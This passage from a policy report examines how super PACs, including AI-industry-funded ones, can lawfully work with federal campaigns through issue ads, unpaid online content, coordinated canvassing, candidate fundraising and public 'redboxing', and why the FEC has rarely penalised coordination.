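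The standard therefore allows many ads about legislation to be coordinated with campaigns. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, planned a multimillion-dollar campaign of issue ads. Such an ad could thank or criticise a named legislator, and the legislator's campaign could help plan it if it ran outside the windows. Two 90-day windows cover about a quarter of a House member's two-year term and 8 per cent of a senator's six years. Most political advertising runs during the windows, so the time outside them matters less than those fractions suggest, but it is most useful to a group with enough money to start early.

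### Unpaid internet content

The FEC's 2002 rules excluded the whole internet from the definition of "public communication". After a court rejected that exclusion, the FEC's *Internet Communications* (2006) added only paid ads on other people's websites. The current definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public communication*, covers material that someone places or promotes "for a fee" on another person's website, device, app or advertising platform. A super PAC's paid ads on Facebook or a streaming service can therefore be coordinated communications, but posts on its own website and unpaid posts on social media cannot.

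The words about promotion come from the FEC's *Technological Modernization* (2024), which took effect in March 2024. They apply only when someone pays the website or platform to spread the content further. Covington's *Despite Political Divide, FEC Found Common Ground in '24* (2025) notes that the definition excludes payments to influencers for posting on their own accounts. When the FEC was considering the change, Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023) reported that influencers would not have to disclose such payments either.

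AI groups already use influencers. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a critic of the industry, summarises a *WIRED* investigation. According to the release, Build American AI used vendors to cultivate left-of-centre influencers, and industry talking points then appeared in undisclosed ads on TikTok and Instagram. Promoting an industry's views differs from promoting a candidate, but on Covington's reading, a super PAC could pay the same people to praise a House candidate and clear every post with the campaign, and the posts would not meet the content part of the test even on the day before the election.

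In 2024 the appeals court in Washington limited the exemption. In a case about the super PAC Correct the Record, it held that the FEC could not exempt every expense with some remote connection to a later internet post. Posting the results of a campaign's research or polling online does not by itself exempt the payment for that work from limits.

### Door-to-door canvassing

Campaigns also spend heavily on paying people to knock on doors. In January 2024 Texas Majority PAC, a state committee that works to elect Democrats, asked the FEC whether it could plan a paid canvass with federal candidates. Its vendors would write leaflets and a script, and canvassers would visit more than 500 homes just before an election. The material could openly ask for votes. The committee expected to learn the campaigns' private plans and conceded that this would count as substantial discussion.

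The FEC nevertheless approved the plan by four votes to two, because it concluded in *Advisory Opinion 2024-01* (2024) that a canvass is not a "public communication". The statute's list of public communications does not mention canvassing, so the commissioners had to decide whether it was general public political advertising. They reasoned that advertisers normally pay to reach an audience that someone else, such as a newspaper or television station, has built. The canvassing vendors had no audience of their own, and the committee would choose which doors they knocked on. The commissioners added that talking to voters face to face is a traditional grassroots activity, unlike mass media.

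The FEC also has a broader rule, 11 CFR 109.20, for other coordinated spending. The commissioners held that this rule covers only spending that is not for communications, so it did not apply to leaflets and scripts, which are communications. A canvass therefore falls outside both rules, because it counts as a communication but not the kind the advertising rule covers.

The two dissenting commissioners had supported a different draft. It compared canvassing with phone banks and mass mailings, both on the statute's list, and noted that the FEC had previously treated some door-to-door material as public advertising. The comparison is a good one because a committee that rents a phone bank can also choose whom to call, and a caller speaks to one voter at a time.

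The opinion has limits. If the committee gives a campaign its canvass data for less than the market price, the discount is a contribution. The plan also excluded reuse of the candidates' own campaign material. But anyone whose activity is materially the same can rely on the opinion. Trister, Ross, Schadler & Gold's client notice *New FEC Advisory Opinion Enables “Coordinated” Canvassing* (2024) says that it is open to organisations and political committees generally. An AI-funded super PAC could pay for canvassers in a House race after agreeing on the script and the neighbourhoods with the candidate's staff.

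Republicans made the most conspicuous use of a ruling that Democrats had sought. The Washington Examiner's *How Democratic attorney Marc Elias's legal tactics also helped Trump this election* describes how the ruling allowed Donald Trump's 2024 campaign to make canvassing agreements with outside groups, including America PAC, which Elon Musk funded. According to Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025), America PAC spent more than $230 million supporting Trump, and canvassers paid by Musk knocked on close to 11 million doors. Only part of that money went to canvassing. Trump's political director said the ruling let the campaign spend more on advertising and paid contact with voters, because outside groups took over some of the campaign's costs.

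Campaign Legal Center sued in May 2026 to overturn the opinion. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) relies mainly on the statute, which treats all coordinated "expenditures" as contributions and makes no exception for canvassing. The FEC had accepted that the canvassing costs were expenditures. The complaint also alleges that none of the groups that announced plans to coordinate canvassing reported any coordinated spending. Some reported canvassing costs without saying whether they had coordinated, and some nonprofits reported nothing.

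One argument for the FEC's reading is that if the general rule covered every communication that fell outside the advertising rule, the windows and other content standards would achieve nothing, because the general rule would catch whatever they let through. Campaign Legal Center replies, drawing on the 2005 court decision, that the FEC may use content standards to work out whether an ad is meant to influence an election, but not to exempt spending that plainly is. The critics have the better argument, because a June ad about a bill might be meant to influence only the bill, while a canvasser's script asking people to vote for a candidate is plainly meant to influence an election.

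The Republican National Committee (2026) asked to join the case to defend the opinion, calling coordinated canvassing "exactly the kind of engagement our elections should encourage". The FEC's docket for the case (2026) listed no ruling on the merits as of August. The FEC could not easily have changed its position on its own, because it lost its quorum of four commissioners in May 2025 (*Defendant Federal Election Commission's Response to Motion to Intervene*, 2026).

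The four-vote majority had also loosened the rules on text messages in 2022, when it decided that fundraising texts to people who had signed up for them were not public communications. Campaign Legal Center argues that this decision lets super PACs pay for much of a candidate's fundraising.

### Candidates raising money for super PACs

A candidate may help a super PAC raise money, within limits separate from the three-part test. Since 2002, federal law has barred federal candidates from soliciting "soft money", meaning funds from sources or in amounts that the law forbids for contributions. Super PACs rely on such funds, so a candidate may not ask an AI investor to give a super PAC $5 million.

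In a 2011 opinion requested by two Democratic super PACs, the FEC let candidates solicit up to $5,000 from an individual for a super PAC, which is the yearly limit for gifts to an ordinary PAC. It also let them speak and appear as featured guests at super PAC fundraisers where other people ask for unlimited sums. A candidate can therefore speak to a room of AI investors and ask each of them for $5,000, and the super PAC's director can then ask for $5 million at the same event.

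None of this makes the super PAC's later ads coordinated. The Code of Federal Regulations even exempts public appeals in which a candidate raises money for another committee, unless the appeals promote the candidate or attack an opponent. The candidate must still stay out of decisions about ads, but will have a good idea of who is paying for them.

Candidates have more freedom to raise money for ballot measures. In 2024 four FEC commissioners let them seek unlimited donations for a Nevada abortion-rights committee that was also registering voters and getting them to the polls, provided the candidates did not ask for money specifically for registration or turnout. By the same reasoning, a House candidate could ask an AI company for millions of dollars to support a state ballot measure on AI, and benefit if the measure's supporters turned out to vote. Campaign Legal Center thinks the commissioners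 misread the 2002 law, which contains no such condition.

### The case for narrow rules

The main defence of narrow rules is that members of Congress have to talk to the people their laws affect. A member drafting an AI bill will hear from developers, unions, civil liberties groups and safety organisations, and many of them also run ads. Suppose a group discusses the bill with her on Monday and on Wednesday runs an ad urging her to support it. If any conversation could count as "consultation", the group might face an investigation into its emails and a penalty for an ad about legislation. A large company can pay lawyers to manage that risk, but a small group is more likely to cancel the meeting or the ad.

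A federal court took this concern seriously in a 1999 case about the Christian Coalition, a conservative advocacy group. It rejected the FEC's broad theory of coordination as too great a burden on ordinary contact between candidates and constituents, and set out a narrower test. The FEC wrote that test into its next set of rules. Congress repealed those rules in 2002 and told the FEC not to require agreement or formal collaboration, evidently because it thought the rules allowed too much. Even so, the judges who later rejected the FEC's windows accepted that the agency could draw a bright line, which lets speakers know in advance what is legal.

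The worry about chilling speech is most convincing for conversations about policy, some of which the exception for policy questions already protects. It is much less convincing when a spender and a campaign knowingly plan election spending together. Texas Majority PAC, for example, told the FEC that it would consult candidates and use what it learned.

In 2010 the FEC considered but did not adopt a standard that would have covered any public communication made to influence an election under an explicit agreement between the spender and a candidate or party. People generally know whether they have made an explicit agreement, so the standard would not have restricted ordinary meetings. Speakers might still have argued over what counts as influencing an election, the kind of vagueness that troubled the Supreme Court in *Buckley*.

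## How the FEC has enforced the ban

No more than three of the FEC's six commissioners may belong to the same party. Opening a case takes four votes, so one party's commissioners can't open a case alone, but three of them can block one. Between January 2010, when the Supreme Court decided *Citizens United*, and September 2023, the FEC's lawyers recommended pursuing coordination in 59 cases, and by the FEC's count the commissioners agreed in seven of them.

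### From complaint to penalty

Suppose a watchdog group suspects that Ellen Marsh's campaign manager told the AI-funded super PAC when to run its ads. Like anyone else, the group can file a sworn complaint with the FEC. The FEC notifies the super PAC and the campaign within five days and gives them 15 days to respond. The FEC's lawyers then study the complaint, the responses and public records, and write a report recommending what the commissioners should do.

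Four commissioners must find "reason to believe" that somebody broke the law before the FEC's lawyers can demand phone records or question a campaign manager under oath. This finding means only that the complaint deserves investigation. If the facts are already clear, the commissioners can skip the investigation and offer a settlement.

After an investigation, the lawyers may recommend a second, more serious finding that there is probable cause to believe someone broke the law. If four commissioners agree, the FEC must try for at least 30 days to reach a settlement, which usually includes a fine. The FEC can't impose a fine for coordination on its own, so it has to sue the super PAC if the group refuses to pay.

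| Stage | Votes needed | What happens without them |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint, response and staff report | None | – |
| Reason to believe | Four | No investigation, and the case usually ends |
| Subpoenas | Four | The lawyers depend on voluntary answers |
| Probable cause | Four | No penalty |
| Settlement | Four | No agreement |
| Lawsuit against the spender | Four | The spender can refuse to pay |

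A tie has the same effect as a defeat because the law requires four votes "without regard to how many Commissioners are currently serving", as the FEC told Congress in *Attachment I*. Even a majority of those voting can fall short, as happened in 2021, when commissioners voted three to two to pursue complaints that the National Rifle Association (NRA) had coordinated with candidates. The sixth commissioner had recused himself, so the complaints failed for lack of a fourth vote.

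When a vote fails, the commissioners normally close the file, and those who opposed action write a statement of reasons. Courts treat that statement as the FEC's explanation, even if only half of the commissioners who voted wrote it. The complainant has 60 days to sue. In that lawsuit, the court can only decide whether the dismissal was contrary to law and, if so, give the FEC 30 days to correct it; it cannot fine the super PAC.

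A complainant can also sue the FEC if it has done nothing for 120 days. If the FEC then ignores a court order, the complainant may sue the spender directly. In November 2021, a judge allowed Giffords, a gun-control group that had complained to the FEC about the NRA, to bring such a suit.

### The votes in 59 matters

In its *Responses to Supplemental Questions from the Minority Members* (2023), the FEC gave Congress enforcement figures that covered three kinds of violation bearing on outside spending. The commissioners followed their lawyers' advice much less often on coordination than on the other two.

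| Alleged violation | Matters in which lawyers recommended reason to believe | Matters in which commissioners found it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination, since January 2010 | 59 | 7 | 12% |
| Corporate contributions, since January 2010 | 81 | 49 | 60% |
| Foreign money, since January 2012 | 29 | 15 | 52% |

The same commissioners, with the same party divisions, voted on all three, so a general tendency to deadlock can't explain the gap. Complete deadlock is also less common than the FEC's reputation suggests. Of 471 matters that the commissioners discussed in closed session between April 2019 and September 2023, 63 per cent had at least one vote in which no position won four supporters, but only 14 per cent split that way on every vote except the one to close the file.

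The FEC's *Attachment J-1* (2023) lists how each commissioner voted in the 59 coordination matters. In 45 of them, the lawyers' recommendation failed because the commissioners split by party. The Republicans opposed it or, in two cases, abstained, while the commissioners in Democratic seats supported it. (One of the latter, Steven Walther, was an independent who usually voted with the Democrats.) In four other matters, at least four commissioners from both sides rejected the lawyers' view. The commissioners unanimously dismissed one of these matters, a complaint about ads for John Hickenlooper, a Democratic Senate candidate in Colorado.

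That leaves ten matters with some finding of reason to believe, three more than in the FEC's letter. The FEC did not explain the difference, but five of the ten findings were only partial, with the commissioners acting against one or two minor participants and tying 3–3 on the main ones. Another of the ten predates *Citizens United*, since two of the commissioners who voted for the finding had left the FEC by early 2008.

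The 59 matters involve fewer than 59 separate disputes, because the FEC gives each complaint its own number. Seven are about the NRA, and five are about the super PAC Correct the Record and Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. Counting disputes instead of matters would reduce the failures more than the findings, but it would not change the overall pattern.

### Super PACs in the record

About fifteen of the 59 matters are named after super PACs, including the Republican-aligned American Crossroads and the Democratic-aligned Senate Majority PAC. None of these received four votes to find reason to believe.

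Of all the matters on the list, the FEC came closest to penalising a super PAC for coordinating with a candidate in two named after John Kasich, a Republican candidate for president in 2016. They involved New Day for America, a super PAC that supported him. The commissioners first tied 2–2 and later voted 4–0 that there was reason to believe a violation had occurred. The FEC's lawyers then recommended a finding of probable cause, but the commissioners rejected it 4–2.

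The other findings concerned candidates, a party's spending, a nonprofit corporation and a publisher. The list mentions settlements with only two groups of respondents, and neither includes a super PAC. It gives no penalty amounts.

### Whether anyone has paid a fine

In May 2019 the FEC told Congress that it had not penalised anyone for illegal coordination since *Citizens United* (NationofChange, *Federal Election Commission lays bare internal conflicts and challenges*, 2019). The findings in the later list are consistent with this, because a finding of reason to believe carries no penalty and the two recorded settlements came after that statement.

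The larger settlement was with A360 Media, the publisher of the *National Enquirer*. In 2016 the company, then called American Media, paid a former model $150,000 for her story of an alleged affair with Donald Trump and did not print it. It later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had worked with Trump's campaign to keep the story from influencing the election. In 2021 it agreed to pay the FEC $187,500. The commissioners had voted 6–0 to act against the company and one other respondent, but they tied 3–3 on the FEC lawyers' recommendations against Trump and his campaign.

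The other settlement was with a congressional candidate and concerned the reuse of campaign material. The case began as a complaint about Russian interference in the 2016 election. Later accounts that report only one coordination fine since *Citizens United* presumably include A360 Media's and omit this one. By either count, none of the known fines was for a super PAC's ads.

The Justice Department can also prosecute coordination as a crime if it was knowing and willful. In 2015 Tyler Harber, who had managed a Republican House campaign in Virginia, was sentenced to two years in prison after admitting that he had helped a super PAC buy $325,000 of ads for his own candidate. It was the first federal prosecution for this kind of coordination. Harber had worked with both the campaign and the super PAC and had lied to the FBI, so his case was much easier to prove than one based on a single phone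 call would be.

Newer figures in the FEC's *Responses to Questions from the Minority Members* (2025) help explain why coordination cases are hard to win, though the document does not update the agency's count of coordination findings. Among matters that closed in fiscal year 2024, the commissioners approved 26 of the 35 settlement offers their lawyers recommended, but only 6 of the 27 investigations. The year before, they approved 30 of 42 settlement offers and 4 of 18 investigations.

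Many violations, such as a contribution over the limit, show up in a committee's own accounts, and the FEC can settle those with little investigation, but a private conversation between a campaign and a super PAC doesn't show up there. In the Marsh example, the lawyers need an investigation to learn about the phone call, but the commissioners may see no reason to approve one without evidence of the call.

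The FEC's enforcement division also shrank, from 59 employees in 2012 to about 38 in 2024. By February 2025 it had 195 open cases and was actively investigating five.

### Correct the Record

The super PAC Correct the Record announced that it would coordinate with Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, so the FEC hardly needed an investigation to discover contact between the two. The group's founder, David Brock, described it as "basically under the thumb" of the campaign. According to Campaign Legal Center, which filed a complaint in October 2016, the group spent over $9 million on opposition research, training and booking campaign spokespeople, producing videos and contacting reporters. An individual could give Clinton's campaign only $2,700 per election.

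Correct the Record believed that the FEC's exemption for unpaid internet content allowed the arrangement. The FEC's lawyers disagreed and recommended that the commission find reason to believe a violation had occurred. In 2019 the commissioners split 2–2, with Walther and the Democrat Ellen Weintraub supporting the finding and the Republicans Caroline Hunter and Matthew Petersen opposing it.

Hunter and Petersen read the exemption as covering the cost of producing online material as well as posting it. They therefore excluded spending on research, staff pay and video production if it contributed to something the group put online for free. For the remaining spending, they saw too little evidence that the campaign had been involved in particular payments. Campaign Legal Center (2020) called this reading a "radical expansion" in its court brief.

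The two commissioners' position has some merit. The FEC had written the exemption broadly in 2006 to protect political speech online, and a group that had read the rule and announced its plans could reasonably object to a penalty based on a narrower reading. The commissioners' treatment of the remaining spending is harder to defend. When a group says it coordinates its work with a campaign, the FEC has good reason to ask which payments were involved, and a finding of reason to believe would have let its lawyers investigate.

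Campaign Legal Center sued, and a district judge first ruled that it had no right to bring the case. The appeals court in Washington reversed that decision in 2022. The judge then ruled against the FEC's dismissal of its complaint, and the appeals court agreed in July 2024 in *Campaign Legal Center v. FEC*. The appeals court narrowed the exemption and rejected the commissioners' reasons for finding too little evidence of coordination. It relied on earlier decisions in which the Supreme Court said that spending after a "wink or nod" is often as useful to a candidate as cash.

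By then, almost eight years had passed since the complaint. The government has five years from a violation to seek a civil penalty, so the normal deadline for the 2016 spending had expired in 2021. The ruling sent the complaint back to the FEC, which had probably lost its chance to collect a fine and, less than ten months later, had too few members to vote. The decision is more useful as a precedent for later cases.

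### Rick Scott and New Republican

In 2017 Rick Scott, then the Republican governor of Florida, became chairman of New Republican, an existing super PAC. He announced in April 2018 that he was running for the Senate. New Republican, which he no longer chaired, then spent about $30 million helping him defeat the Democratic incumbent, Bill Nelson.

End Citizens United, a group that supports Democrats and stricter campaign finance rules, argued in a complaint to the FEC that Scott had in effect been a candidate while running the super PAC. Candidates may not raise unlimited donations for a group they control, so it mattered a great deal when Scott became one. Scott's side could reply that a politician who has not decided to run may lead a political group like anyone else, and that the law sets no waiting period between leaving a super PAC and becoming a candidate.

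The FEC's lawyers wanted to pursue the claims about Scott's candidacy and fundraising. But New Republican is not on the list of 59 matters, so the lawyers evidently did not recommend a finding under the coordination rules. The list therefore understates how many disputes the FEC has had over candidates' ties to super PACs. A candidate who helps build a super PAC before declaring may know its staff, donors and plans without any later contact that would meet the conduct part of the coordination test.

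The commissioners divided again, and the complaint failed. The Republicans who blocked it invoked prosecutorial discretion, an enforcement agency's power to decide that a case is not worth pursuing. An agency with a backlog and a few dozen enforcement staff needs some power of this kind, but invoking it also made the dismissal much harder to challenge. In 2022 a federal judge ruled that he could not review the dismissal, following a 2021 appeals court decision.

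Courts treated the two dismissals differently because the commissioners had justified them differently. Hunter and Petersen had relied on their interpretation of the law, which judges could examine and reject. When commissioners cite discretion instead, judges have no legal conclusion they are allowed to correct. Some judges on the appeals court have objected that commissioners can protect almost any dismissal by adding a few words about discretion. They worry most when those commissioners make up half the agency or less, because Congress required four votes to act and did not say that three commissioners could decide which laws are worth enforcing.

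### Why there are so few penalties

Super PACs may mostly obey the rules. The large ones employ lawyers who know the coordination test well, and a campaign can legally do so much in public, or through a canvassing agreement, that a secret phone call may not be worth the risk. Fifty-nine matters in almost fourteen years is also a small number compared with the thousands of super PACs that have registered. But good compliance can't explain the outcomes of those 59 matters, because the FEC's lawyers had recommended action in each of them.

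Hidden evidence, like the phone call in the Marsh example, better explains the cases that never reached the commissioners. The A360 Media fine supports this explanation because it followed an admission to criminal prosecutors, who had searched offices and questioned witnesses with powers that the FEC's lawyers lack until they get four commissioners' votes.

In 17 of the 59 matters, the lawyers' recommendation was about republication of a campaign's videos, photos or text. A separate rule treats paying for this as a contribution even if the spender and the campaign never spoke. These matters did not depend on hidden evidence, because anyone could compare the ad with the campaign's material. The commissioners still made no finding in 14 of the 17, and they divided by party in 13 of those.

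In many of these cases, the Republicans argued that using a few seconds of a campaign's footage in an otherwise original ad did not amount to republishing the campaign's material. This is a reasonable reading of an unclear rule, particularly when the clip only shows a candidate shaking hands. But it also means the commissioners are partly responsible for how narrow the rules are, since the lawyers read the same regulations and thought they covered the ads.

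The commissioners have disagreed about what this shows. In 2019, according to the Center for Public Integrity, Petersen and Hunter told Congress that people mistook their "sensitivity to Americans' First Amendment rights" for hostility to enforcement. Weintraub blamed a group of commissioners with an "ideological opposition" to the agency and the law it enforces.

The voting record fits a lasting disagreement over coordination better than it fits general hostility to enforcement or a lack of violations. Republican commissioners joined findings in 60 per cent of the corporate contribution matters, which they would not have done if they opposed all enforcement. If the coordination complaints had been weak, some Democrats would have voted against more of them, and the FEC's lawyers would have recommended acting on fewer. The commissioners also split along party lines when Democrats were accused,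 as with Correct the Record and Senate Majority PAC, so the Republicans were not just protecting their own side.

None of this proves that the accused groups broke the law. The lawyers only recommended investigating or settling, and because the commissioners refused, nobody found out what an investigation would have uncovered. Whichever explanation is right, a super PAC deciding how careful to be faced a very low chance of a penalty. Neither the lack of a penalty nor an unresolved complaint therefore shows whether a group funded by an AI company kept its distance from candidates.

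### Nineteen months without a quorum

The FEC lost the ability to take these votes at the start of May 2025. Two Republican commissioners had resigned that year and President Trump had fired Weintraub, leaving three members. A third Republican, Trey Trainor, left in the autumn to run for Congress. The only commissioners remaining for the 2026 midterms, the first in which AI companies and their backers spent on this scale, were two Democrats, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum.

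Without four members, the FEC cannot hold hearings, issue rules or enforce the law, as Garrett (2025) explains in a report for the Congressional Research Service. Existing rules stay in force, and the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. Committees also had to keep reporting their finances, which is why so much is known about Leading the Future's donors. But the FEC could not authorise a subpoena to find out whether a super PAC had spoken to a campaign.

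The FEC's backlog of unresolved cases had grown past 300 by December 2026, and about a third of those cases were approaching the five-year limit, according to Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*. In those roughly one hundred cases, a spender could escape a civil penalty through delay alone. Complaints about ads from the 2026 campaign are at less risk because the limit for them will not run out until 2031. For a complaint about the 2022 midterms, the FEC has only until late 2027 to complete its investigation and settlement talks.

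In February 2026 Trump nominated two Republican lawyers, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson. The Senate Rules Committee approved them on party lines on 1 December, Greenwood (2026) reported in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*. The full Senate scheduled a vote on more than 100 nominees, including these two, for the evening of 7 December, and Greenwood considered their confirmation likely. In a statement released before the vote, *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, the reform group Issue One urged the restored commission to clear the backlog.

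Confirming both would bring the FEC to four members, two from each party. Every enforcement decision would then have to be unanimous, so a single commissioner could stop a case. The other two seats may stay empty for some time, since Democrats take control of the Senate in January and can then block Trump's nominees. The FEC also had four members when it split 2–2 on Correct the Record.

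## Public instructions from campaigns to super PACs

A campaign can tell a super PAC what to put in an ad without private contact by publishing the instructions. On 11 October 2018 the campaign of Jon Tester, a Democratic senator from Montana, changed 56 words on its website. A red panel about what "Montanans need to know" now linked to a claim that his Republican opponent, Matt Rosendale, was no friend of veterans. The page listed four of Rosendale's votes as evidence and linked to seven pages of supporting documents. Five days later two super PACs, VoteVets and Majority Forward, bought $850,000 of airtime. In their ad, a Vietnam veteran criticised Rosendale for each of the four votes.

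Campaigns publish messages, images and target audiences meant for outside groups, often inside a red border, a practice political professionals call redboxing. Kaveri Sharma's 2021 *Yale Law Journal* article, *Voters Need to Know*, traces it to party staff who wanted to steer super PACs after *Citizens United*. At first, campaigns posted their best attacks on an opponent, but super PACs could not tell which material was for them and which was for voters. After the election, staff from campaigns, parties and super PACs discussed their experiences and settled on the red box as a signal.

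### From the web page to the ad

A redbox usually opens with "voters need to know", or a version that names the state. Campaigns use other verbs to indicate the medium they want. Campaign Legal Center (2023) explains that "need to read" is a request for direct mail, "need to see" for television ads, and "need to see on the go" for ads on social media and streaming services.

The campaign also names its audience, often in terms that mean little to people outside campaign work. In 2022 Robert Asencio, a Democratic House candidate in Florida, posted a message for likely voters, particularly Hispanics "who score between 25 and 70 on Party Support modeling". These scores estimate how likely a person is to back a party. Voters don't know their own scores, so the phrase could only help someone buying ads or mail.

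Many campaigns add documents that back up each claim, which help protect a super PAC if the opponent threatens to sue. They also post stock footage, known as B-roll. Nikki Budzinski, a Democratic House candidate in Illinois, posted B-roll in 2022, and the super PAC Protect Our Future used it in an ad that also followed her redbox. The commissioners have rarely enforced the separate rule on republishing a campaign's material. They took no action over a 30-second American Crossroads ad that used 10 to 15 seconds of campaign footage. Three Republican commissioners have since argued that the rule is unlawful where there is no other coordination.

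Super PAC staff check these pages regularly. According to a consultant Sharma interviewed, the staff complained that watching so many campaign sites took too long, so the parties built websites that collect the redboxes for their races. *Redboxing, Reverse Redboxing, and Buckley* (Sharma, Campaign Legal Center and Bailey, 2026) describes several cases in which a matching ad soon followed a redbox.

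| Campaign | What it published | What followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeanne Shaheen, New Hampshire Senate, 2014 | An attack on Scott Brown's votes for oil company tax breaks | A Senate Majority PAC ad about Brown and oil | 3 days |
| Jon Tester, Montana Senate, 2018 | An attack on Matt Rosendale's votes on veterans | A television ad from VoteVets and Majority Forward | 5 days |
| Jessica Cisneros, Texas House, 2022 | A message for liberals, women and voters under fifty, by mail and online | An online ad from Women Vote, in similar words | 23 days |
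| Julia Brownley, California House, 2022 | A warning to women about Matt Jacobs and abortion, for streaming and online ads | An online ad from Center Forward Committee | 3 days |

The writers chose these cases because the ads matched, so the table can't show how often super PACs ignore a redbox. Some of the themes were also obvious, and any group working in Montana might have looked up a candidate's record on veterans. But the Tester ad used the same four votes within a week, which is hard to attribute to chance. A spokesman for Senate Majority PAC once said that it considers many kinds of information, including polls, research, news reports and what campaigns are saying. That doesn't rule out redboxes, since campaigns write them.

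### Why the FEC allows public requests

Most of the conduct standards in the coordination test have a safe harbor for publicly available information. If a super PAC learns about a campaign's plans from a website or a speech, using that information does not meet the standards for material involvement, substantial discussion, common vendors or former employees. The FEC adopted the safe harbor because any competent super PAC will read the news and often pick the same themes as the candidate without help.

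The safe harbor does not cover a "request or suggestion". The FEC excluded requests when it wrote the safe harbor in 2006, after agreeing with commenters that a candidate could otherwise privately ask for an ad and escape the rules because part of the ad came from public material.

Redboxes fall outside the rules on requests for a different reason, which is that they are public. According to Bailey, the FEC explained in 2003 that a request counts only if the candidate makes it to a select audience, such as a few email recipients or the guests at an invitation-only dinner. A request in a campaign speech, a newspaper ad or a post on a public website doesn't count.

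Suppose Ellen Marsh's campaign manager posts on the campaign website: "Voters need to see in the first half of October that Ellen Marsh voted for a national AI law." The AI-funded super PAC reads the post and schedules its $400,000 ad for those two weeks. The ad remains an independent expenditure, but it would have been an illegal contribution if the manager had given the super PAC the same information by phone.

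The commissioners applied this reasoning to Pete Buttigieg's 2020 presidential campaign. His campaign had used Twitter to call for television ads on particular themes in Nevada, according to the complaint, and VoteVets then spent over $639,000 on such ads. Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Files Complaint Alleging Illegal Coordination Between Buttigieg Campaign and Super PAC* argued that the safe harbor did not apply because the campaign had made a request.

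The commissioners voted four to two to reject the complaint, according to the FEC's *MUR #7700*. Their statement of reasons did not depend on the safe harbor. They wrote that the request standard covers "requests to select audiences, not statements to the general public", and repeated the 2003 example of a web page. The FEC had also said that a finding must rest on specific facts about who asked whom, not presumption.

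The statement's four signers were three Republicans and Ellen Weintraub, the Democrat who had accused some of her colleagues of ideological opposition to the law. So party deadlock, which explains the outcome of so many other coordination cases, doesn't explain this one.

### Sharma's argument that redboxes are illegal

Before that decision, Sharma had argued that redboxes are illegal requests under existing law. The statute covers spending at a candidate's "request or suggestion" and makes no exception for public requests. Courts have read similar words broadly. In 2003 the Supreme Court accepted that a "wink or nod" can be enough. Two years later the appeals court in Washington rejected an FEC fundraising rule that would have let candidates use coded hints as long as they didn't openly ask for money.

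She also argues that, under the FEC's own distinction between select and general audiences, redboxes address a select audience, because ordinary voters don't recognise the signals and have no use for B-roll or targeting data. The FEC's lawyers took a similar view of a 2014 case in which the National Republican Congressional Committee (NRCC), which supports House Republicans, used Twitter accounts to post polling results coded as strings of letters and numbers. The lawyers called this "the internet equivalent of a dead drop", a hidden place where spies leave messages for each other, and recommended enforcement.

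Sharma's point about audiences is persuasive for coded messages but weaker for plain ones, because anybody could understand a call for television ads in Nevada. If an audience counts as select only when the message is coded, a campaign could stay within the law by asking more openly, which would be an odd result for a rule meant to keep spenders independent.

Campaign Legal Center avoids this problem by asking whom the campaign is addressing. A message that everyone can read may still be a request to the few groups with enough money to act on it. This describes redboxes better, but the FEC would have to infer a campaign's intentions from its published speech. Most of what a campaign publishes about an opponent is useful to both voters and super PACs, and the Supreme Court has protected candidates' own speech especially strongly since *Buckley*. The FEC could draw a clearer line by looking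 only for details that voters can't use, such as an ad's medium, audience and dates. Philadelphia and Allegheny County, both in Pennsylvania, have similar rules.

The distinction between audiences comes from the FEC's explanation of its rule, not from the statute, so four commissioners could drop it without waiting for Congress. Super PACs that had relied on the Buttigieg decision could fairly object to penalties for ads they ran before the change.

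Redboxing undermines *Buckley*'s claim that independent ads may do a candidate little good, because the super PAC no longer has to guess what would help. It does less to undermine the claim that a candidate is unlikely to have promised anything in return, because a redbox is open to every donor and offers nothing specific in exchange. Sharma thinks a redbox creates the possibility of an implicit bargain with the donors who pay for the ad. The candidate may well be grateful to those donors, but the Supreme Court does not count gratitude as corruption.

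Sharma also objects that redboxes let candidates avoid blame for attack ads, a concern that doesn't depend on corruption. Redboxes often ask for attacks on an opponent, which voters may dislike. When a super PAC runs the attack, the candidate doesn't have to pay for the ad or appear in it to approve the message, and can even complain about negative campaigning.

### How common redboxing was in 2022

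Gabriel Foy-Sutherland, a political scientist, and Saurav Ghosh, who runs Campaign Legal Center's work on federal campaign finance reform, studied redboxing in the 2022 midterms for the *Election Law Journal*. They searched the Wayback Machine, an internet archive, because campaigns often change or delete their redboxes. They found 429 redboxes from 240 candidates in 130 House and Senate races, according to the newsletter article *Check the (Red) Box*.

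About 470 seats were up for election that year, so candidates in more than a quarter of the races used redboxes. The true share may be higher, since the archive doesn't save every version of every page. Parties posted some of the material. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), which supports House Democrats, posted research on the opponent of Emilia Sykes, a candidate in Ohio. Three weeks later, House Majority PAC, a super PAC that supports House Democrats, ran an ad that made similar points.

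The study found that super PACs often spent hundreds of times as much to help candidates who used redboxes as they spent to help those who didn't. In Campaign Legal Center's *Voters Need to Know that “Redboxing” Remains a Widespread Problem*, Ghosh describes the relationship as a correlation, and the figure doesn't show that posting a redbox caused the difference in spending.

Super PACs spend most of their money on close races and almost none on safe seats. Candidates in close races also have the most reason to post a redbox. Suppose 300 candidates in safe seats attract $10,000 each in outside spending, while 30 candidates in close races attract $5 million each. If only the 30 post redboxes, they each receive 500 times as much as a candidate without one, even if no super PAC reads a redbox. Causation could also run the other way, because a campaign that already expects a super PAC's help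 has a reason to write instructions for it.

A fairer test would compare candidates in equally close races, or check whether spending on a candidate rose after a redbox appeared. The close matches in wording and timing are better evidence that super PACs use redboxes, but they concern the ads' content, not how much the groups spent. *Check the (Red) Box* suggests that outside groups may have planned a wave of negative ads anyway and used the redbox to decide which subjects to put first.

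A redbox probably does little to raise a super PAC's budget, but it gives the campaign some influence over how the group spends it. If the campaign exerted the same influence in a private meeting, the resulting ad would meet the conduct part of the coordination test.

### Redboxes in the 2026 campaign

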